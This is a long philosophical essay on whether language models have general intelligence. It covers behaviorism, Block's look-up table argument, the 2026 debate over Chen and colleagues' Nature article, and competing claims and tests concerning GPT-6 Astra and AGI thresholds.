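Behaviorism holds that a system is intelligent if it can behave intelligently, and that there is nothing further to find out. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block worked out a careful version of this view in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* before attacking it. This version defines intelligence in conversation as the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone might say. The word "capacity" matters because an intelligent person may be paralyzed and unable to respond, or may pretend to be stupid.

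Functionalism also says what a mind is, but most functionalists care about what happens inside it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), the type of a mental state depends on the role it plays in the system, whatever the system is made of. For example, the belief that it is raining is roughly the state that rain normally causes and that leads people who want to stay dry to take an umbrella. A computer could have this belief if its internal states interacted in the right way. But a computer that behaved exactly like a person through a very different internal process might not have it. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar calls this mainstream functionalism and defends a more permissive kind, in which only the relation between inputs and outputs matters.

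One can also leave open what intelligence is and say only that behavior is good evidence of it. A fast marathon time is good evidence that a runner is fit, even though fitness isn't the same as a fast time and a runner could cheat by taking the subway for part of the route. Someone who holds this weaker view can admit that performance sometimes misleads.

The terminology is confusing because a functional definition like Grady and Huang's is closer to behaviorism than to most functionalism. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, describes functionalism as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. This describes behaviorism well, and perhaps Pelczar's view, but most functionalists would reject that assumption.

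### The argument in Nature

The best-known case for treating performance as evidence of intelligence is Chen and colleagues' February 2026 article in Nature. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and assume that humans have it in varying degrees, from children to Einstein. They argue that we infer other people's intelligence from how they behave, talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads, because intelligence best explains what we observe. Since current models perform similarly across a similar range of tasks, they argue, we should draw the same conclusion about the models.

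Johnson, who wrote about the article for the University of California, where all four authors work, describes the three tiers of evidence they use:

| Tier | What it takes | Their verdict in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Met |
| Expert level | Gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Met |
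| Superhuman level | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not required, since few humans manage it |

The first tier adds little to the argument. Johnson mentions a March 2025 study in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans, so they must have been responding to something other than the difference between a person and a machine. Block describes a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It looked for key words, so if someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. The program had about 200 lines of code and no intelligence, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

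The expert tier is much stronger evidence, mainly because it covers so many different tasks. A leaked answer key could explain one good exam result, but it is a poor explanation of good results in law, physics and programming.

The weakest step is the claim that the performances are similar. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI will probably combine superhuman insight with surprising errors that few humans would make, even within one field. A person who could help solve a Millennium Prize problem would be unlikely to misread a pilot experiment as badly as GPT-6 Astra did. If AI's pattern of successes and failures differs this much from a person's, human-like competence is probably not the best explanation of it. Chen and colleagues can still say that the models have another kind of general intelligence, and they do call it alien, but then the comparison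 with people supports their conclusion less directly. *Turing cycles* (2026) describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, which would make the answer to the question in Chen and colleagues' title yes in one sense and no in another.

### Whether intelligence needs goals or a body

Chen and colleagues concede that the models of early 2026 did not form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically acted only after a user gave them a task. They compare such a model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers but only when asked. They think this oracle would be intelligent, and conclude that intelligence doesn't require autonomy.

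Will Conner, in the comments at Daily Nous, objects that a generally intelligent system plausibly has to form new goals in new situations and pursue them flexibly, and that the oracle example doesn't show otherwise. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) develops the objection by arguing that in a truly new situation nobody has specified the task yet, so a general intelligence must be able to work out what is worth doing. If a user has to work this out, the commenter says, the general intelligence belongs to the user.

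This objection is right about intermediate goals but less convincing about final ones. The founder gave the recruiting agent its final goal, but the agent decided by itself to look at conference talks. An agent that couldn't set intermediate goals couldn't figure out much. Final goals are different, since an accountant who gets all her assignments from a manager is no less intelligent for it. Still, some work consists largely of deciding what to do, such as choosing research questions, which models did poorly in 2026.

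Critics also argue that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues call this an anthropocentric bias that people apply only to AI. They say we would consider an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Daniel Story, another reader at Daily Nous, points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, some of which involve moving a body, so they can't easily dismiss such tasks as anthropocentric. Conner adds that Hawking did have a body, and that the real reason to require one is that a general intelligence must get feedback from its environment and adapt to it.

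But a system can get feedback without a body, as coding agents do when they run their tests. So Chen and colleagues could restrict their claim to tasks one can do at a computer, as Mollick does. They would give up little by doing so, and it would avoid the claim about "all" tasks that critics keep reading into "almost all".

### Block's look-up table

Block objects to behaviorism by describing a machine that would hold a perfect conversation without any intelligence. He imagines a large team of programmers who write down every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side always responds sensibly. There are finitely many, because English has a finite number of words and people can only type so many in an hour. To make the responses consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

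Someone then types a sentence. The machine finds all the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random, and types the second sentence of it. After the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. It has the capacity to respond sensibly to anything, so a behaviorist has to call it intelligent. Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the programmer who thought of it deserves the credit.

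He compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. The man plays white in one game and black in the other, and he copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. Anyone who found this out would stop thinking he was good at chess, although his moves would be the same.

Block claims only that some ways of producing intelligent behavior, such as looking up the responses, don't count as intelligence. He doesn't think an intelligent being has to work the way people do. If we met Martians who traded with us, wrote for our journals and made good movies, he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent just because their brains processed information differently.

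The philosopher Tim Maudlin uses the table against Chen and colleagues in his comments at Daily Nous. He says that their definition fails immediately, because a large enough table could do any task with typed inputs and outputs. As an objection to the definition, this is correct. It is much less effective against their claim that performance is evidence, because nobody could build the table. Block works with a rough figure of 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation might contain 100 of them. That makes

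(10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup>

conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the table only has to be logically possible, which is true if the question is what "intelligent" means. But if we want to know why a real system gave a good answer, we can rule out an explanation that wouldn't fit in the universe.

Maudlin responds that language models show that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being that large. This response assumes that the models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny.

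Block's argument about the table also leaves room for intelligent machines. He writes that if engineers gave a machine mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own and not our parents'. The table is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, and it would be just as stupid if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, without programmers. A language model can't store a reply to every possible request, so it has to compute most of its replies. That removes the simplest reason to compare it with the table, but it doesn't show that the computation is rich enough to count as intelligence. Block admits that he can't say much about what this richness would be.

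Pelczar, by contrast, argues that the table has beliefs, desires and intelligence. In his version, a computer running an enormous Excel workbook replaces someone's brain. For every possible input, each sheet lists a response and the next sheet to open, so earlier events affect later responses and the person can still learn. One of his arguments is that natural selection shaped brains mainly for their intelligence and also mainly for the way they turn inputs into useful behavior, so the two are the same thing. He acknowledges that a critic could instead identify intelligence with part of the process in the brain that produces the behavior. The critic seems to have the better case. Natural selection presumably favored memory for its effect on behavior too, but remembering a friend's name happens between being asked for it and answering.

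The table also gets the right result every time without "figuring things out", because every answer was listed before anyone asked. If Grady and Huang would refuse to call it an AGI for this reason, they care at least a little about how a result is produced, as Byrnes explicitly does.

### Whether a machine's origin changes the inference

Maudlin's other argument is more relevant to Chen and colleagues because it is about evidence. He says we consider other people intelligent because we have good reason to believe they are doing something similar to what we do. It matters that they have ordinary human brains and aren't secretly using a phone. Similarly, a glance is normally enough to tell that fruit in a grocery store grew on a plant, but it would not be enough for someone who knew that many people had spent a lot of time making convincing imitations.

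How sure we can be that something is what it looks like depends on how common fakes are. Suppose nobody can tell a wax apple from a real one at a glance, and one in 10,000 apples in a store is wax. A shopper there can be 99.99 percent sure that an apple is real. If nine out of ten apples in a film studio's prop room are wax, an apple there has only a 10 percent chance of being real.

Maudlin is right that fairness doesn't oblige us to draw the same conclusion from the same behavior. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so a model might sound thoughtful only because thoughtful people wrote the text it learned from. But the person in the prop room can test the apple by biting into it. The equivalent for AI is a test that an imitation would probably fail, such as a private game with unknown rules or an unsolved mathematical problem. Good results on such tests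 should lead even someone who began with Maudlin's doubts to think intelligence is more likely.

Maudlin doesn't accept this. When another reader asked whether extremely good results could ever be enough for him to call a very unhuman system intelligent, he said no and cited the table again. But the table shows only that good results don't guarantee intelligence. They could still make it very probable, and Maudlin himself describes the inference from behavior to intelligence as an inference to the best explanation, which never guarantees its conclusion.

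### Similar answers from different processes

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, also argue, with two pieces of evidence, that Chen and colleagues rely too much on behavior. In a tweet reproduced in New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), Capraro writes of the same output coming from totally different "epistemic pipelines".

In 1964, the psychologists Herrnstein and Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without people. The pigeons could then distinguish photographs they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that this doesn't show abstraction or flexible reasoning beyond the task. Their example is a good warning against inferring a whole mind from one skill. However, Chen and colleagues rely on a wide range of skills, whereas a pigeon that can tell these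 photographs apart can't describe them, guess when they were taken, or write a program to sort them.

The other example is a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues, in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The ratings often agreed, but the people and models used different criteria. When the evidence about a controversial source was thin or mixed, people often lowered their confidence or refused to give a firm judgment. The models still tended to give confident ratings, even when told that the evidence was uncertain.

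This is better evidence, because it concerns a difference that matters to anyone who relies on the ratings. But the researchers found it by observing behavior, namely how confident the models were and what reasons they gave. The study therefore shows that final answers alone are not enough evidence, and a supporter of the Nature argument could agree. It also tested models from 2025 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about how late-2026 models handle uncertainty.

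A difference in process doesn't by itself show a lack of intelligence, as Block's Martians illustrate. Quattrociocchi and colleagues need to show that the models' process is worse at things general intelligence requires, such as correcting errors and dealing with new situations. They claim this, but the claim is largely about performance and can become outdated.

### Whether a known mechanism rules out intelligence

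Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, accuses Chen and colleagues of treating minds and models as equivalent black boxes that we can judge only by their outputs. He thinks only the human mind is a black box. When a person behaves intelligently, we have no explanation other than intelligence. For a language model, he thinks we already have a sufficient explanation, because engineers designed it to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, by statistical optimization. Vannacci doesn't consider AGI impossible, but he says that to establish it, one would have to show that the known mechanism can't fully account for the system's behavior.

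Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature article, told Johnson that researchers don't understand why language models turned out so capable, and lack a detailed account of how their abilities emerged. Vannacci argues in *Intelligenza umana e LLM* that a system can be enormously complex without being mysterious, if we know its architecture and what its designers optimized it to do. But we can know both of these and still not know what the model learned. Similarly, we can know that a student studied to pass an exam without knowing whether she memorized old answers or understood the subject.

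A commenter on Leiter Reports points out that developers train models with reinforcement learning as well as prediction. The commenter also cites studies of models' internal workings that are hard to reconcile with the idea that the models only fill gaps between examples they have seen.

Vannacci's standard would be unreasonable even if we understood the models completely. The movement of electrons fully explains what a pocket calculator displays, and the calculator still adds. If a complete physical explanation ruled out intelligence, a complete explanation of the brain would show that people aren't intelligent. Vannacci could answer that we got the concept of intelligence from humans, so humans are intelligent however their brains work. Block considers a similar answer. But then a fully understood mechanism can be intelligent, and Vannacci would have to explain why the one in language models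 isn't.

Behaviorists treat minds as black boxes, but not everyone who explains minds by their functions does. Agüera y Arcas writes in Closer to Truth that his functional view doesn't treat people as black boxes or deny that they have internal representations of the world. Chen and colleagues are harder to classify. They mostly treat behavior as evidence, but when critics say that language models have no model of the world, they reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Ali Hasan, a Daily Nous reader, points out that this conflicts with John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. If giving the right answers is all that is required, following the rulebook is enough, and that view is close to behaviorism.

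Salvaggio says that engineers designed language models to produce the signs by which we recognize thought, so it is circular to use those signs as a test. This is a good objection to the Turing test, since a model trained on human conversation will sound human whether or not it thinks. The objection is weak for mathematics, because a proof that passes the checker is valid even though developers train models to produce correct proofs.

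### What the mathematics of 2026 changed

Several of the critics' factual claims are now out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that AI had solved only isolated open problems, some of which had remained unsolved because they were obscure rather than deep. That was reasonable in early 2026, when most of the examples came from the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It doesn't describe the Navier–Stokes problem, or the wave of solutions to other well-known problems later that year. Their claim that models struggle with long chains of reasoning is also out of date, as is a Leiter Reports commenter's claim that there was no evidence, and no reason to expect any, that language models could produce original proofs.

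Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cited the mathematician Terence Tao for the view that AI's early results came from quickly searching and recombining existing techniques. It is harder to say whether later results have made this view outdated, because nearly all human mathematics also recombines existing techniques. Anyone who says the same about the newer proofs should specify what kind of proof would count as truly new. Otherwise they are open to Chen and colleagues' criticism that a hypothesis scaled back after each new success is "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

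Other claims have held up better. People still chose the famous problems and set up the agents that solved them, so the results give little evidence about whether AI can form lasting goals of its own. They also give little evidence about its reliability in fields where nobody can check the answer automatically. No number of theorems could refute Block, because his point is that behavior alone doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. Maudlin's point about a machine's origin still stands too, though our starting assumptions matter less as the results on new problems get stronger.

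### When mechanism matters to someone who only wants results

Someone who only wants a particular problem solved and can check the solution doesn't need to know whether the solver is intelligent. Even Salvaggio accepts this for programming. He writes that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. But he thinks it matters who or what is behind the words in a study of police brutality or in consoling a lonely person.

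How a system reaches its answers matters when a buyer has to predict how it will do on new cases. Two agents might each get 95 percent of a company's test cases right. One works out every case from the facts. The other looks for a similar case in its memory. If it finds none, it guesses, and 20 percent of its guesses are right. All the test cases are familiar, so their scores are the same. If 40 percent of next year's cases are unfamiliar, the first agent will still get about 95 percent right, while the second will get 65 percent (0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 20).

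The buyer could discover this by testing the agents on unfamiliar cases, without looking inside them. But knowing something about how they work helps in choosing the right tests. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical research in which models stayed accurate even when key inputs were missing. If a doctor diagnosed fractures equally well with and without the X-rays, the hospital would want to know what she was basing her diagnoses on, even if her record was excellent. The models also became unstable after minor changes to the cases.

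The legal philosopher Brian Leiter gives an example of a failure that one might predict from a model's training data. He says law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Judges sometimes have reasons that aren't strictly legal, such as their views on economic policy, but they leave these out of their written opinions. A model trained on those opinions therefore isn't exposed to the real reasons. A law firm that wanted to predict appeals would benefit from knowing this, whether or not it considered the model intelligent.

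Leiter thinks more capable models won't solve this problem, because judges' unstated reasons are missing from the text they train on. That probably goes too far, since legal scholars, including Leiter, have written a great deal about those reasons, and the pattern of decisions may reveal some of them too. One commenter suggested that developers could train a model to reason more like a judge. Another replied that the failure would show ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. That seems right, but the firm would lose the same cases either way.

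Explanations of this kind can be wrong, and a wrong one leads to bad predictions. In the same discussion, a commenter reported that the statistician Gary Smith had asked the models of the time to draw a possum with labelled body parts. They drew the animal well but attached the labels almost at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot. The commenter blamed the models' lack of experience of the world outside text. Another commenter, who works on computer vision, thought that developers had trained the vision and language parts separately and joined them badly, and expected developers to fix this within one to three years. A publisher of biology textbooks should keep paying an illustrator if the first explanation is right, but could try again with the next model if the second is.

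## When the threshold counts as crossed

Someone who accepts performance as evidence of intelligence still has to decide how much performance makes a system an AGI. "The ability to figure things out" doesn't help with this, because the ability comes in degrees and the phrase sets no minimum.

### The heap argument

This is an old problem in philosophy. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so it seems that no amount of sand can be a heap. The same argument works for AGI:

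1. A system that can solve only one problem is not an AGI.
2. If a system is not an AGI, being able to solve one more problem doesn't make it one.
3. So no system is an AGI, however many problems it can solve.

This argument must be flawed, because the same reasoning also works in reverse. A system that beats every human at everything is surely an AGI. If losing the ability to solve one problem never stops a system from being an AGI, then a system that can't solve any problems is an AGI too.

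The standard reply is that a word can have clear cases on both sides without an exact boundary between them. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and three sensible people would start to call a system an AGI when it can do 400, 500 and 600 of them, respectively. All three would agree that a system that can do 300 isn't an AGI and that one that can do 700 is. Wherever a person draws the line, some single task makes the difference, so the second step of the argument is false. It looks true because no single task makes the difference for everyone.

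The argument also assumes that systems improve one problem at a time. A new model may solve thousands of problems that the previous one couldn't, so a single release could in principle take systems from clearly below the threshold to clearly above it.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, compares approaching AGI to driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. Someone driving from Chicago can choose the right road without knowing exactly where the Bay Area begins, and its borders start to matter only near the end of the trip. Similarly, the vagueness of "AGI" did little harm while AI was plainly far from it.

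The comparison explains why the definition seems more urgent now than it did in 2005. But people were already arguing about the border in 2023, so the argument isn't strong evidence that AI is near it. A car is also in only one place at a time, whereas AI has gone well past any reasonable border in mathematics and may still be some way short of it in running a shop.

### Vagueness and ambiguity

"AGI" is both vague and ambiguous. It is vague because, like "bald", it has no sharp boundary. Two people can agree on everything about a man's hair and still disagree about whether he is bald. "AGI" is also ambiguous because, like "bank", it has several meanings. People who disagree about whether a system is an AGI may be using different definitions, such as one based on paid work and another based on how fast the system learns.

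The phrase "the ability to figure things out" leaves six parameters open, including the range of problems and the comparison group. If each had only three sensible settings, the phrase would have 3<sup>6</sup> = 729 possible meanings.

Choosing a number, such as 500 of the 1,000 tasks, removes the vagueness. The number is arbitrary, because nothing important separates 500 from 499, but that is often acceptable. A country that lets people vote at 18 can't show that 18 is better than 17 years and 11 months, but it needs a line somewhere and has good reasons not to put it at 5 or 40.

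People who set exact thresholds can still disagree about whether a system qualifies if they measure different things. One person might require success on 500 out of 1,000 tasks, while another requires a certain learning speed. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft set a fairly exact threshold of $100 billion in profit, but profit isn't a measure of intelligence.

### What Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang said

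OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At the launch briefing, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there." TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes this and his milder remark that "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies as AGI. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that Brockman also told reporters AGI had come in bits and pieces instead of the one big moment he had once predicted.

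When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack that Siegler quotes. OpenAI's launch posts listed benchmark results and didn't use the term AGI.

Brockman explained his view at more length in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He called AGI a "blurry thing" and said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. He cares whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, and considers it a detail whether it remembers things by changing its weights or by writing notes.

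This is a functional definition, somewhat more demanding than Sequoia's because it includes learning. But Brockman didn't say how much a system has to learn, how fast, or compared with whom. Referring to "most people's" threshold is a sensible way to handle a vague word, since people draw the line in different places. It also turns the claim into a prediction about what people will say, and he offered no evidence for that prediction.

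Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was blunter, writing on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) describes the rest of the post as largely about hardware. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and another 400,000 were on the way. Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, the birthplace of AGI. Crusoe built OpenAI's data center there. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February.

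Roytburg (2026) points out in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang's post didn't mention building a billion-dollar company, his measure of AGI in March. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that this remains hypothetical until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, has done it.

The AGI Society found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web, however, reports that Brockman used the definition "generally smarter than humans", and attributes it to OpenAI's charter. The charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, although OpenAI has used the other phrase elsewhere. Even if Brockman had that phrase in mind, it doesn't specify which humans to compare against or how to check.

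### How experts replied

Gary Marcus replied within hours that Jensen Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus calling the post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". His criticism of the post is fair, because the number of chips was the only thing in it that readers could check.

In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales is confident that people will find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but such failures would refute only the claim that Astra matches people at every cognitive task, and many definitions of AGI require only most of them.

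Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularize the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first point is an odd argument against AGI, because a system that could do everything Goertzel can do at a computer would satisfy most definitions. He presumably meant the particular jobs he had given it. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet. That objection assumes a definition like Chollet's, based on efficient learning.

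Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, made the most general objection. She doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI, because she thinks no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge it against. If she is right, nobody can establish that Astra isn't an AGI either, so her argument supports withholding judgment rather than denying that Astra is one.

The economist Basil Halperin suggested to Roytburg looking at real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation. By his rule of thumb, each percentage point of extra economic growth that investors expect adds about a point to real rates. If they expected AI to raise growth by 10 points, real rates would be near 10 percent. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centers, but Astra's release added little. Halperin also cites research by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam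 Farboodi, who found that long-term government bond yields have on average fallen slightly around major AI releases.

This is decent evidence that investors don't expect an economic explosion soon, but weak evidence about AGI. A system could match an average adult at everything and still add little to growth if it cost more to run than the adult's salary. Investors can also be wrong. Halperin's other evidence was his own test, in which GPT-5.6 moved his old playlists to Spotify but needed three hours of supervision. That result is weak evidence about Astra because it came from a different model.

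### Which tests people had run on Astra

The AGI Society tried to supply the missing standard by comparing Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. Some require abilities that a language model alone can't show. To pass Steve Wozniak's coffee test, for example, a machine must go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. Nils Nilsson's employment test measures the share of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably.

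Nobody had tried Astra on several of the tests. The AGI Society relies on results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers can't explain by how they built it. The main independent result for Astra itself was from ARC Prize's test on unfamiliar games. OpenAI also reported its own scores, including 97.6 percent on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, 72.6 percent on a computer-use test, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench.

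It's often reasonable to assume that a new model can do what an older one could. If GPT-4.5 could pass for a human in conversation, Astra probably can too. But the assumption is sometimes wrong, as when Claude Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor on one of the Witness puzzle games.

The AGI Society concluded that the published evidence did not yet justify saying that Astra was AGI. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* explains that the comparison separates direct tests of Astra from earlier models' results, estimates, and abilities for which no comparable test was found. Astra may have the untested abilities, so the gaps in the evidence don't count against it, but they are a reason not to be sure either way.

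### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

In his reply to Jensen Huang, Marcus pointed to a list of ten tasks from a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agree that doing eight of the ten would be strong evidence that AI had become general. They describe four of the tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work, and four as close to the limit of what the most proficient people can do. In the order of their list, that gives:

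| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new movie, know when to laugh and explain the plot; answer similar questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without making things up; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs |
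| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Only six tasks are below the top level, so a system must complete at least two top-level tasks to reach eight, which hardly any human could do. Most well-educated adults can't write an Oscar-caliber screenplay, yet Roytburg presents the list as a way to make "well-educated adult" concrete. The list also predates the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues that contains that phrase. A reader of the original post objected that the top tasks verged on superintelligence.

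Nobody seems to have run the full list on Astra, though some results are relevant. The unfamiliar games from ARC Prize resemble the video game task, but they are much smaller than most commercial games. OpenAI used Astra to put its Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer can check. That is one success at a task for which the bet's revised terms require 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The Navier–Stokes solution might count as a Nobel-caliber discovery, but a different OpenAI model found it.

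Marcus and Brundage anticipated that last problem by ruling out ten completely separate systems. They allow some tailoring to each task, within a budget of roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, and a panel of judges decides whether the systems are general enough. Brundage risked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, although the money goes to charity. Those odds normally make sense only for someone who thinks the chance of winning is above about 91 percent.

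### The Riemann hypothesis and self-driving cars

In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. Elon Musk said this showed that superintelligence had arrived. As NDTV (2026) reported, the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that there was still no "level-5" autonomous driving, meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. LeCun wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while developers have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

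Other users of X had two good replies: the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and self-driving cars already carry paying passengers and drive better than people, whatever counts as level 5. LeCun could answer that those years include very little driving, and that he didn't mean a service confined to certain places.

His examples are strong evidence against Musk's claim if superintelligence has to include physical skill, but much weaker evidence against AGI under the many definitions that leave out physical tasks, including the Marcus–Brundage list. They also compare different systems, since the software in a robotaxi didn't prove the Riemann hypothesis. A fairer test of whether the mathematical model can figure things out would be to give it a car, cameras and a safe place to practice, and see how long it takes to learn to drive or to build a program that can.

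### Moving the goalposts and lowering the bar

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard. Musser writes that the field redrew the boundary between humans and machines after each advance in chess, Go or conversation to keep the two distinct, but that the leading AI companies have lately been trying to erase the distinction.

Changing a standard for general intelligence is sometimes right, but it is suspicious when the only objection to the old standard is that a machine met it. Many people once thought a machine would need something like general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Then Deep Blue did it mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves, and it could do nothing except play chess. This showed that a machine could win at chess without general intelligence, so people had good reason to stop using chess as a test of it.

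Forrester, a research firm that advises businesses, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. He helped write the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues but answered Jensen Huang with the ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. The accusation is partly unfair, because the list was already 20 months old when Astra came out. But someone who has published several tests can cite whichever one the newest model hasn't passed, and requiring Oscar-caliber work sets the standard well above ordinary human intelligence.

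People can lower the bar just as easily. Jensen Huang used a billion-dollar company as the measure in March but gave none in September. OpenAI's charter requires a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, but Brockman spoke instead of an "era". The best agent on the Remote Labor Index was still far short of the charter's "most", although that agent wasn't Astra.

For September 2026, the charge of lowering the bar is the stronger one, because Brockman and Jensen Huang never stated a standard that others could examine. Marcus's tasks may be too hard, but anyone can read them and argue that they are.

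### Fixing the rules in advance

The obvious remedy is to write the test down before seeing the results. Forrester did this in August 2025, when it defined AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It also described four stages, beginning with "competent". In September 2026 it announced that Astra had reached the first stage and that AGI had therefore arrived.

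The example shows that written criteria aren't enough to settle whether the threshold has been crossed. Forrester's definition of AGI requires autonomy across domains, but its first stage of AGI requires only effective work within one domain under close supervision. A system can therefore reach that stage without meeting the definition. Forrester's analysts also say that Astra barely passes two of their three criteria, and that it loses what it learns when each session ends. They wrote the criteria, graded Astra and announced the result themselves.

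Aguilera Briones proposed a way to catch such problems in June 2026. The framework judges definitions of AGI by how well they could settle a public dispute. Each definition gets a rating of low, partial or high on five criteria:

- **Testability:** competent people could agree on whether a system has passed.
- **Generality:** the definition requires breadth across areas that the claimant can't choose afterwards.
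- **Autonomy:** it says whether the system must set its own goals, whichever answer it gives.
- **Comparison:** it says exactly what standard or which people the system has to match.
- **Stability:** any changes apply only to future results, and earlier results remain interpretable.

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from a verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can appeal, and who may change the rules. Aguilera Briones deliberately doesn't combine these into a total. The definition in OpenAI's charter gets "partial" on all five criteria. The popular idea that an AI is an AGI once it outperforms humans at cognitive tasks does worse. It is rated low for generality because the claimant can choose the tasks.

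Aguilera Briones doesn't rate "the ability to figure things out", but the definition would clearly do badly in the audit. It gives no condition under which a system fails, no range of problems and no fixed comparison, and its authors would be listed as investors in several of the companies whose agents they say qualify. The Marcus–Brundage bet would do much better, since it has a deadline, a pass mark and judges whom both sides choose. Even so, "Pulitzer-caliber" is vague, and rules made in advance need a procedure for amendments, since Marcus and Brundage had to clarify the obituary task and soften the mathematics task after publishing the list.

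The framework is designed for reaching public verdicts, but Aguilera Briones acknowledges that a definition can have other purposes. A government that wants an early warning should accept some false alarms, as people do with smoke detectors. A court deciding whether a contract has ended should be stricter. The same evidence about Astra could reasonably be enough for the government but not for the court.

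### Levels in place of a verdict

Another option is to report how far a system has progressed instead of whether it has crossed the threshold. Morris and colleagues do this with their levels of AGI, which they modeled on the levels of driving automation that LeCun used in his reply to Musk.

Levels make the vagueness less important, although the boundaries between them are still blurred. People who disagree about whether Astra is at the top of one level or the bottom of the next already agree on roughly where it stands, and their dispute matters less than one about whether it is an AGI at all.

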